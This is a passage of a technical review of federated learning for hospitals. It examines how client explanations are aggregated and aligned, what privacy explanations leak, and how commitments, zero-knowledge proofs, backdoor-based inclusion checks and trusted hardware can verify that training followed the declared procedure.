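*Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations* (Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) describes iFLASH, a system in which the server sends the record to be explained to every client. Each client explains it with SHAP and returns the values with a quality score, and the server combines the clients' results.

The simplest way to combine them is to average, and the Shapley value's additivity gives a good reason to do so. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ background records out of $n$ in total, then

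$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\phi_j^{(k)}=\phi_j^{\text{pooled}}.$$

For any model, the weighted average equals the explanation the pooled background would give, as long as the hospitals use all their records and calculate exact values. Computing it requires only a sum, so it works with secure aggregation.

Real systems fall short of this because exact values take too long to compute. Each client in iFLASH condenses its data into 32 to 40 background records. Bonsignori and colleagues therefore compared plain averaging with seven rules that give more weight to clients with better predictions or more faithful explanations. To measure faithfulness, a client replaces one feature at a time with its local average and checks whether the features with the highest SHAP values cause the largest falls in the predicted probability. The score runs from −1 to 1.

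The most successful rule averages, for each record, only the explanations from the quarter of clients whose explanations are most faithful. On a dataset of seven kinds of bean, split evenly among 12 clients, it had an average rank of 1.6 among 11 methods. Plain averaging ranked 6.9, and an explainer with access to all the data ranked 8.6.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule selects clients by the same score that decides the ranking. The gain was also small. Average faithfulness on the bean dataset rose from −0.26 to −0.21, and a negative score means the explanations tended to rank features in the wrong order. The choice of background records mattered more. SHAP-FL, a rival method that uses plain averaging but builds its background differently, scored 0.59 against the top-quarter rule's 0.17 on one split of an income dataset, but −0.65 against 0.06 on one split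 of a diamond dataset.

Comparing faithfulness also doesn't reveal which hospital's background data is appropriate. In the shadow-and-marker example, setting a feature to a hospital's own average lowers the score by exactly the SHAP value that hospital computed for it, so both hospitals' explanations are perfectly faithful.

With 50 to 150 clients, the rules gave almost the same results. Bonsignori and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out when many clients contribute, which suggests that much of the disagreement in those federations was noise. The effect would be small with only three hospitals.

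A bigger obstacle for hospitals is that iFLASH sends the record being explained to every client. If hospital A wanted an explanation for one of its patients, B and C would receive that patient's X-ray and report. The method is safer with public probe records. Hospital C has no X-rays to use as background, so it couldn't help explain an X-ray in any case.

A common background would remove this source of disagreement. Bonsignori and colleagues describe a method that builds one by clustering the clients' data jointly, but they consider it a privacy risk because it sends the resulting reference set to the server.

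### Models that need no separate explainer

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each feature its own small neural network and combined the outputs by addition:

$$g(E[y])=\beta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_j(x_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the network for feature $j$, $K$ is the number of features, $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta$ is a constant, and $g$ puts the prediction on a suitable scale, such as log-odds. A plot of $f_1$ shows what the first feature contributes at every value. If all hospitals use the same model, they all see the same curves and there is no drift.

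Nanda, Balija and Sahoo (2025), in *FedNAMs*, trained such models across three clients. They describe the shared model both as the average of the clients' parameters and as the average of their curves, but these can differ. In the earlier example of two clients whose models always output zero, the average of the curves is also zero, while averaging the parameters gives a model that returns its input unchanged. A hospital therefore needs to plot the shared model's own curves, since the average of the clients' plots may describe a different model.

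On heart-disease records, maximum heart rate contributed most at two clients (4.49 and 5.23), while sex contributed most at the third (4.63). Nanda and colleagues suggest that differences between clients may reflect their data or the model's sensitivity to a feature. Repeated training runs would help distinguish these explanations, but Nanda and colleagues report none. They also give no accuracy figures to support their claim of minimal accuracy loss, and their table for the wine data repeats the heart-disease numbers.

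An additive model cannot learn interactions between features, so it could not, for example, use the word "scar" in a report to discount a shadow on the X-ray. This may matter little in some clinical tasks, since the intensive-care models tested with InterSHAP mostly added up separate contributions. But one network per pixel would be useless for X-rays, and one network for the whole image would itself need to be explained.

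### Training clients to agree

Wasif and colleagues keep an ordinary model and train the explanations to agree. Their method, xFedAlign, works as follows in each round:

1. The server sends out the shared model and a reference explanation for each class, called the Global Explanation Prior.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, as in federated averaging.
3. Every second round, the client also trains a surrogate, a small model that imitates the main model's predictions.
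4. The client calculates how much each feature contributes to the surrogate's score for a class. It scales the contributions to add up to 1 and averages them over its records.
5. It keeps the largest values (128 of 784 pixels for handwritten digits), rounds them and adds random noise.
6. It adjusts the surrogate to bring its explanations closer to the reference.
7. It sends its model and its noisy explanations to the server.
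8. The server averages the models. It takes the median of each explanation value and rescales the medians to form the next reference.

For step 4, the client adds up gradients while the input grows from zero to its actual value $z$:

$$E^{(c)}=\int_0^1 \nabla_z g^{(c)}(\tau z)\odot z\;d\tau$$

Here $g^{(c)}$ is the surrogate's score for class $c$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

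The distance between a client's explanation $P$ and the reference $Q$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\ln\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The distance between two explanations is 0 if they are identical and 0.693 if they have no feature in common. For example, explanations of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.051 apart. The drift index is the average of this distance over all clients and classes.

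Wasif and colleagues tested the method with eight clients on six datasets, two each of images, text and tabular data. The table compares the drift of the method's explanations with the drift of those each client computes alone, for an even split of classes and a very uneven one ($\alpha=0.1$).

| Dataset | Local, even | Local, uneven | xFedAlign, even | xFedAlign, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
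| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.302 | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.166 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.045 | 0.129 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Adult (income) | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| German Credit (loans) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Comparing the local columns roughly separates noise from real differences. On an even split, the clients hold random shares of the same data, so their drift comes from chance differences in data, training and explanation. For news topics, drift was no higher on the uneven split, so this noise accounts for all of it. For digits, drift rose more than fivefold, so most of it came from the uneven split. Some of that rise may be noise, because a client with few examples of a digit gets a rough average explanation for it.

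### What lowered the drift scores

Wasif and colleagues measure drift for xFedAlign against the shared reference that the clients trained to match, but for local explanations they measure it against the clients' average. The choice of reference can change the score even if the explanations stay the same. Two clients with explanations of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) have a drift of 0.051 against their average, but 0.096 against the first client's explanation. The scores of 0.076 and 0.110 for digits are therefore not directly comparable. The average distance between pairs of clients would be a fairer measure, since it needs no reference.

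The alignment step also had only a modest effect. In separate runs on digits, drift was 0.084 with the full method, 0.093 without alignment, and 0.133 without the random noise. The noise lowered drift about five times as much as alignment did in these runs, although Wasif and colleagues call alignment the main source of consistency.

The paper suggests that a little noise smooths out quirks in the clients' explanations. But if the system worked as the paper describes, the noise was much larger than the explanation values. The values for a digit add up to at most 1, so the 128 that a client keeps average no more than 0.008, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. After the server takes the median over eight clients, the noise is still around 0.04. The reference would then be mostly noise, and clients could match it more closely without agreeing about which pixels matter.

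Alignment changes the surrogate but not the diagnostic model, so it preserves accuracy but doesn't make the hospitals' models use the same evidence, even when it lowers drift. In the earlier copy dataset, where either of two bits reveals the label, a surrogate can match the model's predictions perfectly using either bit. Alignment could therefore make every hospital's surrogate use the first bit even if the models use the second.

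Deletion and insertion tests check whether highly ranked features affect the output. On uneven digits, xFedAlign scored 0.843 on insertion and local explanations scored 0.737, where higher is better. But turning alignment off in separate runs left the deletion and insertion scores almost unchanged, so the advantage came from another part of the method.

Some of the accuracy results are also hard to explain. On an uneven split of brain scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease, xFedAlign reached 77.9% accuracy, while ordinary federated averaging reached 46.4%, worse than guessing. Since alignment doesn't change the main model, a gap this large suggests that the training runs or the comparison were unstable. This was the method's only medical test, and it used just one modality.

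### A median that secure aggregation cannot provide

Wasif and colleagues say that clients send their explanations through secure aggregation, which they assume in their privacy proof reveals only an average. But their algorithm has the server take a median, which it can't work out from the average. For example, the values 0, 0 and 0.9 have the same average as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but the first set has a median of 0 and the second has a median of 0.3. The proof's appendix doesn't resolve this contradiction. A federation would need a special protocol for medians, or trusted hardware that processes each client's values and releases only the median.

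Replacing the median with an average would weaken the protection against dishonest clients. When a fifth of the clients sent manipulated explanations, the set of the 128 most important pixels changed by 1.6% with xFedAlign and by 38.3% with the other methods. When two-fifths of the clients did, the set changed by 38.3% with every method.

The proof that drift shrinks from round to round has a gap too. It assumes that the median never moves further than the average change in the clients' values. If three clients report 0, 0.5 and 1, and the 0.5 changes to 0.6, the median moves by 0.1 but the average change is only 0.033.

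The formal privacy guarantee also gives no value for $\varepsilon$, its main parameter. The proof allows one client's data to change its explanation by up to 10, which is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise. The actual limit is about 1.4 because the values add up to 1, but that is still 14 times the standard deviation, for a single class in a single round. The noise can therefore obscure a typical pixel's value but fail to hide an explanation concentrated on one pixel.

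Wasif and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which digits were in the training data. The attacker's success rate was between 43% and 57% for every method, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They count xFedAlign's 43.4% on the even split as the best result, but an attacker who is right 43.4% of the time can reverse every guess and be right 56.6%. The test gives little evidence that any method protects privacy better than the others.

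### When hospitals should disagree

Suppose hospital A treats intensive-care patients, for whom a blood marker is the best sign of pneumonia. The marker has an importance of 0.6 at A and 0.1 at hospitals B and C. The median is 0.1, so alignment pushes A's value towards 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged. Doctors at A would then read that the marker hardly matters for their patients.

Wasif and colleagues recognise that a single global explanation can misdescribe individual clients, and they encourage agreement with a soft penalty instead of forcing it. But they do not test whether a correct minority explanation survives alignment. Researchers could test this by giving one client a feature that is useful only to that client and comparing the feature's importance with and without alignment.

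Older work suggests this concern is justified. Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that combining explanation scores across clients dilutes local patterns. Only one of those studies had measured how federated training affects explanations. The review covered work up to April 2023, before any of the three systems above.

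Disagreement between clients' explanations can also be useful. Jagtani, Ropinski and Kasneci, in *Explainable Federated Learning*, compare features' effects across clients to detect concept drift, a change in how the features relate to the outcome. This comparison might give the first sign of a new scanner at one hospital, and aligning the explanations could hide that sign. It is safest to keep each hospital's unaligned explanation alongside the shared one and investigate large differences between them.

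### Agreement between modalities

Balija (2025), in *FedMM-X*, deals explicitly with multimodal federations. The system was evaluated on questions about images and on image captions, with 10 to 20 simulated clients, some of which held only images or only text. Each client explains its predictions separately for each modality. The consistency score is the cosine similarity between these explanations for the same input:

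$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\mathbf e_{\text{image}}\cdot\mathbf e_{\text{text}}}{\lVert\mathbf e_{\text{image}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf e_{\text{text}}\rVert}$$

FedMM-X scored 81.3%, compared with 72.5% for an earlier multimodal method and 67.2% for federated averaging. Its training penalized inconsistency between modalities, so a higher score was to be expected.

A high score isn't necessarily good. Suppose the explanations cover two findings, a lung shadow and a fever. The X-ray can show only the shadow and the report mentions only the fever, so the explanations are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their similarity is zero, even though the model is using both sources sensibly. A model that ignored the fever and took the shadow from both sources would score 100%. The measure also requires image patches and words to share one list of features, and Balija doesn't explain how to match them.

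FedMM-X also uses the score in training, giving more weight to clients with more coherent explanations. This may help against attackers. When 20% of clients were adversarial, FedMM-X kept 91.2% of its original accuracy, compared with 78.4% for federated averaging. But the weighting could also reduce the influence of an honest hospital whose X-rays and reports contain different information. It is also unclear what score a hospital with only one modality should get.

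### What explanations reveal

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of the conflict between privacy and explanation. Attackers have used explanations to find out whether a person's record was in the training data, infer sensitive attributes, copy the model and reconstruct a whole training set. Explanations that show real cases reveal data directly.

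SHAP values can reveal a hospital's averages. In the shadow-and-marker example, the server knows the patient's values, the model's weights and the credits that hospital A returned. It can rearrange the formula to get

$$\mu_j=x_j-\frac{\phi_j}{w_j},$$

which gives $1-0.4/2=0.8$ for the shadow and $1-0.8/1=0.2$ for the marker. These are exactly A's averages, and the server needed only one record to find them. As with repeated modality scores, comparing A's averages before and after it adds a patient could then expose that patient's values.

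More complex models don't allow such a simple calculation, but Bonsignori and colleagues acknowledge that the values may still contain information about local data and that iFLASH offers no formal guarantee. Secure aggregation would hide each hospital's averages from the server, but it would also rule out weighting rules that require the server to see each hospital's explanation.

### How privacy noise affects explanations

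Noise can enter the model during training or be added to an explanation afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied noise in the model in *Balancing Privacy Protection and Interpretability in Federated Learning*, using image classifiers trained with 100 clients. They examined Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the image regions that support a prediction. It does this by adding up the network's internal feature maps, each multiplied by a weight. If two maps have weights of 0.5 and 0.1, noise of −0.3 and +0.3 changes these to 0.2 and 0.4, and the heat map highlights the wrong region.

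The noise visibly degraded the heat maps, but it also damaged the models. The table shows accuracy with and without the noise. The total $\varepsilon$ was 1 for digits and 5 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Even, no noise | Even, noise | Uneven, no noise | Uneven, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.7% | 86.1% | 97.0% | 71.5% |
| Blood cells | 92.0% | 50.8% | 89.3% | 45.4% |
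| Animals | 69.9% | 53.1% | 58.1% | 39.0% |

A poor heat map from a noisy model may accurately explain a poor model. To check this, an auditor would have to run deletion tests on the noisy model, because comparing its heat map with the noise-free model's shows only that the two models differ.

Li and colleagues try to preserve the heat maps by adding no noise to the most important weights in selected layers. Accuracy on evenly split blood-cell data was 69.7% when they added noise to a quarter of the weights in those layers, compared with 62.6% when they chose that quarter at random. But differential privacy requires protection for everything released that depends on the data, so the stated $\varepsilon$ no longer applies when some weights are left exact.

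Adding noise only to the explanation leaves the model unchanged, but the noise obscures more of the explanation the more detailed it is. Suppose hospital A publishes the average importance of each image region over its 200 patients, with every patient's values adding up to 1. Replacing one patient can change the published values by at most 0.01 in total, so noise with an average size of 0.01 per region is enough for $\varepsilon=1$. The average importance is 0.020 with 49 regions, twice the noise, but 0.0013 with 784 regions, about an eighth of the noise. Hospital A could therefore publish a coarse map of which parts of the lung matter while protecting each patient, but the noise would hide most of the detail in a pixel-level map.

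## Proving that training followed the declared procedure

Suppose again that hospital C suspects the server of giving its updates too little weight. C can't check this from the finished model, because many combinations of updates and weights lead to the same parameters, so it needs a process audit. In *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025) want a federation to be able to prove afterwards which rules applied, who contributed and what privacy protection the data had, without revealing the data. In practice, the federation must prove which program ran, on which inputs, and how much noise it added before it released anything.

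Secure aggregation does not prove that training followed the declared procedure. Onobhayedo and Oamen point out that a server could still forge the total, leave out a hospital or ignore the declared privacy budget. The server's logs are weak evidence, because the server writes them. The rules also have to be fixed in advance. A server that adopts a new rule in round 100 and backdates it to round 95 can make almost any past conduct look compliant. Onobhayedo and Oamen's design therefore imposes a waiting period between proposing a rule and applying it, but they have not built the system.

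### Commitments that add up

A commitment lets a hospital fix a secret number now and reveal it later, with no chance to change it in between. The Pedersen commitment to a number $m$ is

$$c=m\,G+o\,H,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are public and $o$ is a random number that the hospital keeps secret. To open the commitment, the hospital reveals $m$ and $o$, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

A toy version uses $G=7$, $H=30$ and the weighted updates from the secure-aggregation example, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101.

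| Hospital | Update $m$ | Random number $o$ | $7m+30o$ | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 328 | 25 |
| B | −3 | 45 | 1,329 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 635 | 29 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 2,292 | 70 |

The three commitments add up to 70, which is also the commitment to the total. If the server announces totals of 6 and 75, anyone can check them against the published commitments. If the server left out hospital C, its totals would be 1 and 55, which give 41 instead of 70.

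With such small numbers, a dishonest server could search for a false pair that fits, such as totals of 1 and 93, which also give 70. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair. But a second pair always exists, so a commitment reveals nothing about the update inside it, however powerful the attacker's computer.

Multiplying a commitment by a public number multiplies the value inside it, so the hospitals could commit to their unweighted updates and let anyone apply the agreed weights. This would settle C's suspicion. They could also add up their random numbers by secure aggregation, so that the server learns only the two totals. A plain weighted sum can therefore be checked even when visibility is restricted.

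### Zero-knowledge proofs

Many federations do more than add updates together. If they also exclude updates that look malicious, a checker needs to know something about each hidden update. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a statement about secret values is true without revealing anything else about them. An honest prover always succeeds, and a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of success.

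Suppose hospital A wants to prove that it knows the numbers inside its commitment of 25.

1. A picks two more random numbers, 9 and 50, and publishes the remainder of $7\times9+30\times50$, which is 48.
2. The checker picks a random challenge, say 3.
3. A answers with $9+3\times4=21$ and $50+3\times10=80$.
4. The checker calculates $7\times21+30\times80$ and $48+3\times25$. Both leave a remainder of 22, so A passes.

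The numbers 9 and 50 mask the secrets 4 and 10 in A's answers. Anyone who could answer two different challenges could work out the secrets from the answers, so a prover who doesn't know the secrets can prepare for only one challenge. Real systems have so many possible challenges that such a prover has almost no chance of guessing the right one. They also usually replace the checker's challenge with a number computed from the public statement, so the prover can publish a complete proof without exchanging messages with the checker. Longer proofs of this kind can show that one hidden number is the product of two others, or that it lies in a given range.

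### Proving that the server excluded the right updates

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, use such proofs to check a server that excludes outliers. Each round works as follows:

1. Each client scales its update to a standard length. It publishes a commitment to every parameter and to the original length, and sends the server the values themselves.
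2. The server adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between each update and the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. It excludes updates whose similarity is below a public threshold $\tau$ and averages the rest.
5. It publishes proofs that it calculated the similarities, applied the threshold and averaged the remaining updates correctly.

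The commitments go on a public board that nobody can edit afterwards. Checkers confirm that the proofs cover every valid submission on the board, so the server can't drop one without being detected.

Division and square roots are expensive to prove, so the researchers rewrite the threshold test. For a reference $\bar{\mathbf w}$ and an update $\mathbf w_i$, a similarity of at least $\tau$ is equivalent to

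$$\langle\bar{\mathbf w},\mathbf w_i\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad\langle\bar{\mathbf w},\mathbf w_i\rangle^2\ge\tau^2\,\lVert\bar{\mathbf w}\rVert^2\,\lVert\mathbf w_i\rVert^2 .$$

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten characters, tweets and synthetic tabular data, with 20 or 30 clients and six kinds of attack. Accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than in a federation without attackers, consistent with the loss of less than 4% that they report as their main result. Taking the median of the updates reduced accuracy by 2.8 points, but a median requires sorting, which is much harder to prove. Their earlier method, which also uses operations that are hard to prove, reduced accuracy by 1.8 points, so making the rule verifiable reduced accuracy by about one more point.

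The proofs, measured separately, took minutes to generate and check and took up hundreds of megabytes. Larger models would be a problem because the calculation works only while its whole numbers stay below a limit. The paper's formula for that limit implies that the prototype's settings allow about 740,000 parameter values per round, counted across all clients. Three hospitals that each train a ResNet-50 image encoder would submit about 75 million. A larger elliptic curve would raise the limit, but the main proofs grow in proportion to the number of values, so generating and checking them could take hours.

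The scheme protects updates from the public but not from the server, which receives every update in plain form. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately did not address this problem. In the three-hospital federation, the server could still try to reconstruct the radiology reports.

A multimodal federation could also follow the rule and still get a bad result. Suppose the model has one image-encoder parameter and one report-encoder parameter. Hospital B can change only the first and C only the second, while A changes both equally. After scaling, the updates are (0.71, 0.71) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. A's similarity to the reference is 1, while B and C each score 0.71. With the threshold of 0.903 from the overhead tests, the server would exclude B and C, which hold 80% of the patients, and the proof would confirm that it followed the rule. The protocol would also hide the exclusions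 from B and C. Testing each encoder separately, among the hospitals that hold its modality, would avoid this.

A checkable record is hard to publish safely. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier scheme that publishes masked gradients so that anyone can check which ones the server rejected. But the published algorithm multiplies every entry of a gradient by the same random number and varies only the sign, so zero entries stay zero and the relative sizes of the others don't change. For the keyboard models described earlier, the public record would show which words a user had typed.

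### A proof about accuracy and a signal in the model

*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) has each client test the shared model on its own data and give a zero-knowledge proof that the model's loss, a measure of error, is below a public threshold. The server learns only whether the client passed. On handwritten digits, a proof took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to make and 0.3 seconds to check, and its size was 0.79 kibibytes.

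These proofs take few resources because they establish very little. According to the limitations section, the current version checks only the comparison with the threshold, although the method section describes a proof that covers the model's whole calculation. A client could therefore make up a loss of 0.1 and correctly prove that it is below 0.5. The results on motion data from phones also suggest that the proofs check very little. The average proof size there was 0.26 kibibytes, exactly a third of the size for digits, but only a third of the clients submitted a proof, so the lower average probably comes from counting clients that sent nothing.

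A complete version would be useful for the modality scores discussed earlier, which a hospital can currently falsify. The hospital could commit to its patients' records and then prove that it had calculated its X-ray score from them. Proving every step of a large image encoder would take far more computation than proving the comparison that Commey and colleagues tested.

*Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) describes a way for clients to check, without cryptographic proofs, that the server included their updates. In each round, one secretly chosen client plants a signal in its update by stamping a small coloured patch on some of its images, giving them all the same false label and training on them, with the effect amplified tenfold. The client then tests the new shared model on the stamped images. If at least 70% get the false label, the client concludes that the server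 included its update. When the server left the update out, about 10% did.

The method works with secure aggregation because the signal is inside the update before masking. It is also fast. For a ResNet-18 image model it took 1.03 seconds per round, while LightVeriFL, a cryptographic scheme that uses Pedersen commitments, took 1,934 seconds. If the server omits a random fraction $\rho$ of clients in each of $k$ rounds, the probability of catching it is

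$$1-(1-\rho)^k,$$

or 99.997% for a tenth of the clients over 100 rounds.

The secrecy of the schedule is a weak point. Each client checks the result at a fixed interval and announces whether it accepts it. Unless that announcement is anonymous, the server learns the schedule after one cycle and can omit hospital C whenever C isn't checking.

The signal also can't show that the server used the right weight, because it might still be strong enough to pass if the server used 0.4 instead of 0.5. And because the signal resembles an attack, a rule that excludes outliers might remove it, so the method could conflict with that of Lesaignoux and colleagues.

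Every client finishes by training its copy of the model on clean data to erase the false labels, and does not share the result. Each hospital then has a slightly different model, so an auditor would have to examine all of them. Qin and colleagues tested only image models, so hospital C, which has only reports, would need a different kind of signal.

### How hardware proves which program is running

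A trusted execution environment can check much more complicated procedures, because it runs ordinary programs. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, describe how a phone checks one before it sends any data:

1. The operator publishes the program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The protected hardware produces a signed report with the hash of the program it is running, the program's settings and the material for an encryption key.
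3. The phone compares the report with the published hash and checks the settings and the signature.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts its data so that only that program can read it.

This procedure is called remote attestation. Srinivas and colleagues used it at Meta to collect statistics from nearly 100 million Android devices, though not to train models.

Attestation alone doesn't stop an operator from running an approved program too often. If a program adds fresh noise each time, averaging 100 runs cuts the noise to a tenth. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a key service, which also runs in protected hardware. Each upload comes with an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and how many times each may do so. The key service releases decryption keys only as that policy allows. It stores the record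 of past uses together with the keys, so an operator who wipes the record also makes the data unreadable.

The policies and the key service's software go into a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can secretly remove entries. Phones accept only software and policies in the log, so an outsider without access to any phone can find every program that could ever process the data. Eichner and colleagues also suggest that clients could require an independent auditor's signature, although Google's system did not require one. In a medical federation, a regulator could sign the policy before any hospital uploads data.

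### Google's production system

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains language models for its Android keyboard with this design. The phones upload encrypted training data instead of calculating updates, and the protected hardware does the training. The access policy contains the full text of the Python program that may use the data. A main machine runs the program and passes work to others after checking their attestation reports. Only the main machine can release unencrypted results.

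The system also has to handle crashes without weakening privacy. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206. It may restart from round 200 or later, but not earlier, because repeating round 195, for example, would produce a second round-200 model with different noise. Someone comparing the two models could learn more about the data than the privacy budget allows.

Collecting the data first improved both privacy and coverage. For a Japanese model, the old system took 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

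For an English model, the new system had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run for about 1,800 rounds before using any upload twice. Over 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. Because devices repeat less often, the new system needs less noise to give the same protection.

Daly and colleagues then compared an English model from the new system with the one in use, on 3.5 million devices per group. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The privacy budget fell from 0.641 to 0.215, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), where lower is more private. A standard formula converts a zCDP budget $\rho$ to the more familiar $\varepsilon$:

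$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta=10^{-10}$, the budgets correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one. Ignoring $\delta$, one device's data could make a given result at most about 4,100 times as likely under the old guarantee and 106 times as likely under the new one. The new guarantee is much stronger, though still loose in the worst case, and outsiders can now check that the program enforces it.

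The evidence comes from small text models with at most 10 million parameters, while the BERT encoder for radiology reports has about 110 million. The system also doesn't fully block side channels, which are clues an operator can observe from outside, such as timing, message sizes and patterns of memory use. The operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Deleting old data on time depends partly on a clock that the operator controls.

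A public program protects people only if someone reads it carefully. The paper illustrates the interface with a short program that adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running sum and releases the result. Suppose the sum is 100 without a certain person and 103 with that person. A result of 111, 112 or 113 is then possible only if the person took part, in which case the chance of getting one of them is 1 in 7. No serious privacy guarantee would allow that, but attestation would still confirm that exactly this program had run.

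The system also lets a developer keep one step secret, provided the step processes each user's data separately. Differential privacy holds whatever that step does. But the secrecy leaves a serious gap in an audit of a multimodal model, because the step could blank every X-ray before training and the public program would look the same. A medical federation should require the program to check the hash of every such step against a published value.

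### Running an explanation inside protected hardware

The same design could probably run an interpretability program on the hospitals' records and release only protected totals. Google already does something similar with text. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a language model inside protected hardware that sorts transcripts from a recording app by topic. The model reads one upload at a time and is reset after each, and only differentially private totals leave the hardware.

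For the pneumonia model, the program could remove the X-ray from each record and measure how much the diagnosis changes. The average change over the 500 patients with X-rays at hospitals A and B would need noise with an average size of only 0.002 for $\varepsilon=1$, by the same calculation as for hospital A's average score. The program could also swap report headings between hospitals, a test no hospital can do alone, which would reveal the influence of a heading that never varies within one hospital.

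Shapley values for the hospitals would be harder to release, even though the program could evaluate every group of hospitals. One patient's record can affect the whole course of training, so its effect on a model's accuracy can't be guaranteed to be small. The program would have to train every model with differential privacy or add so much noise to the scores that they became useless.

The hospitals would also have to choose these tests in advance. An access policy can list several programs, so a training program and an explanation program could use the same upload. But if an auditor later noticed something odd, the hospitals would have to upload the data again under a new policy before the auditor could run a new test. The design is therefore poorly suited to open-ended work, such as browsing a sparse autoencoder's features.

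Explaining a finished model in protected hardware looks more practical than training it there. Cheu and colleagues ran a language model with 4 billion parameters in such hardware, 400 times the size of the largest model that Daly and colleagues trained. Eichner and colleagues list joint training by separate organisations as a future use, but none of these systems has processed medical images.

### Trusting mathematics or hardware makers

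| Method | What a successful check shows | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up commitments | the total includes every committed update at the agreed weight | elliptic-curve mathematics |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | the server applied the exclusion rule and averaged correctly | the same mathematics, and a server that keeps the updates confidential |
| Commey and colleagues | a number is below a threshold | the client's honesty about the number, and a secure initial setup |
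| Qin and colleagues | one client's update affected the model | a secret schedule |
| Daly and colleagues | only the published program could read the data | the hardware maker, and no successful side-channel attack |

Mathematical proofs still require some trust in people. Someone has to run the public board and make sure that each hospital joins only once. The proof system that Commey and colleagues use also needs a setup that creates secret numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. A future server with a quantum computer might be able to forge commitments, but it could not recover the updates inside those already published.

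A hardware failure could be much worse, because an attacker who obtained the key that signs attestation reports could imitate an approved machine and receive the keys to patients' records. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret seed behind such keys from one generation of AMD server processors, using only software. Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold if either the hardware works as promised or the operator is honest. They exclude physical attacks, so a hospital that hosted the hardware itself would be a poor choice of operator.

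If the three hospitals only want to check a weighted average, commitments with secure aggregation are the safer choice, because the records never leave the hospitals. Protected hardware is worth its extra risk when the hospitals need a calculation that masked sums can't support, such as testing the model across hospitals. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining hardware with cryptographic protection, so an attacker would have to break both.

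### What no process proof can show

All these methods start from the data a hospital supplies, so Hospital C could invent 500 reports, commit to them and pass every check. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't block fake inputs. Differential privacy stops an operator from using fake inputs to isolate a real person's data, but it doesn't make a model trained on them any more accurate.

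Process proofs don't catch honest mistakes in the data either. Suppose an export error at hospital A attaches each X-ray to the next patient's report. The commitments match, the approved program runs and the noise is correct, but the model learns from 200 mismatched pairs. A process proof would also miss a file of CT scans labelled as X-rays. It can't show that the model's predictions have a sound basis, since a model trained exactly as agreed may still recognise an image's source instead of the disease.

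Commitments do make it easier to inspect the data later, because a hospital that has committed to each record can't replace the bad ones before an inspector arrives. The inspector could choose 50 of hospital A's 200 records at random, have the hospital open those commitments on site, and compare them with the original scans and reports. If 10 of the 200 records were wrong, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

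## Testing the finished model without the training data

In a behaviour audit, the auditor runs the finished model on data from patients with a known diagnosis. This might catch the mismatched X-rays and reports that process checks miss, because a model trained on them would probably be poor at using the two together. The audit can also test what the model reveals about the people whose data it was trained on, and whether it has behaviours that ordinary patients' data never triggers.

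### Where to run the tests

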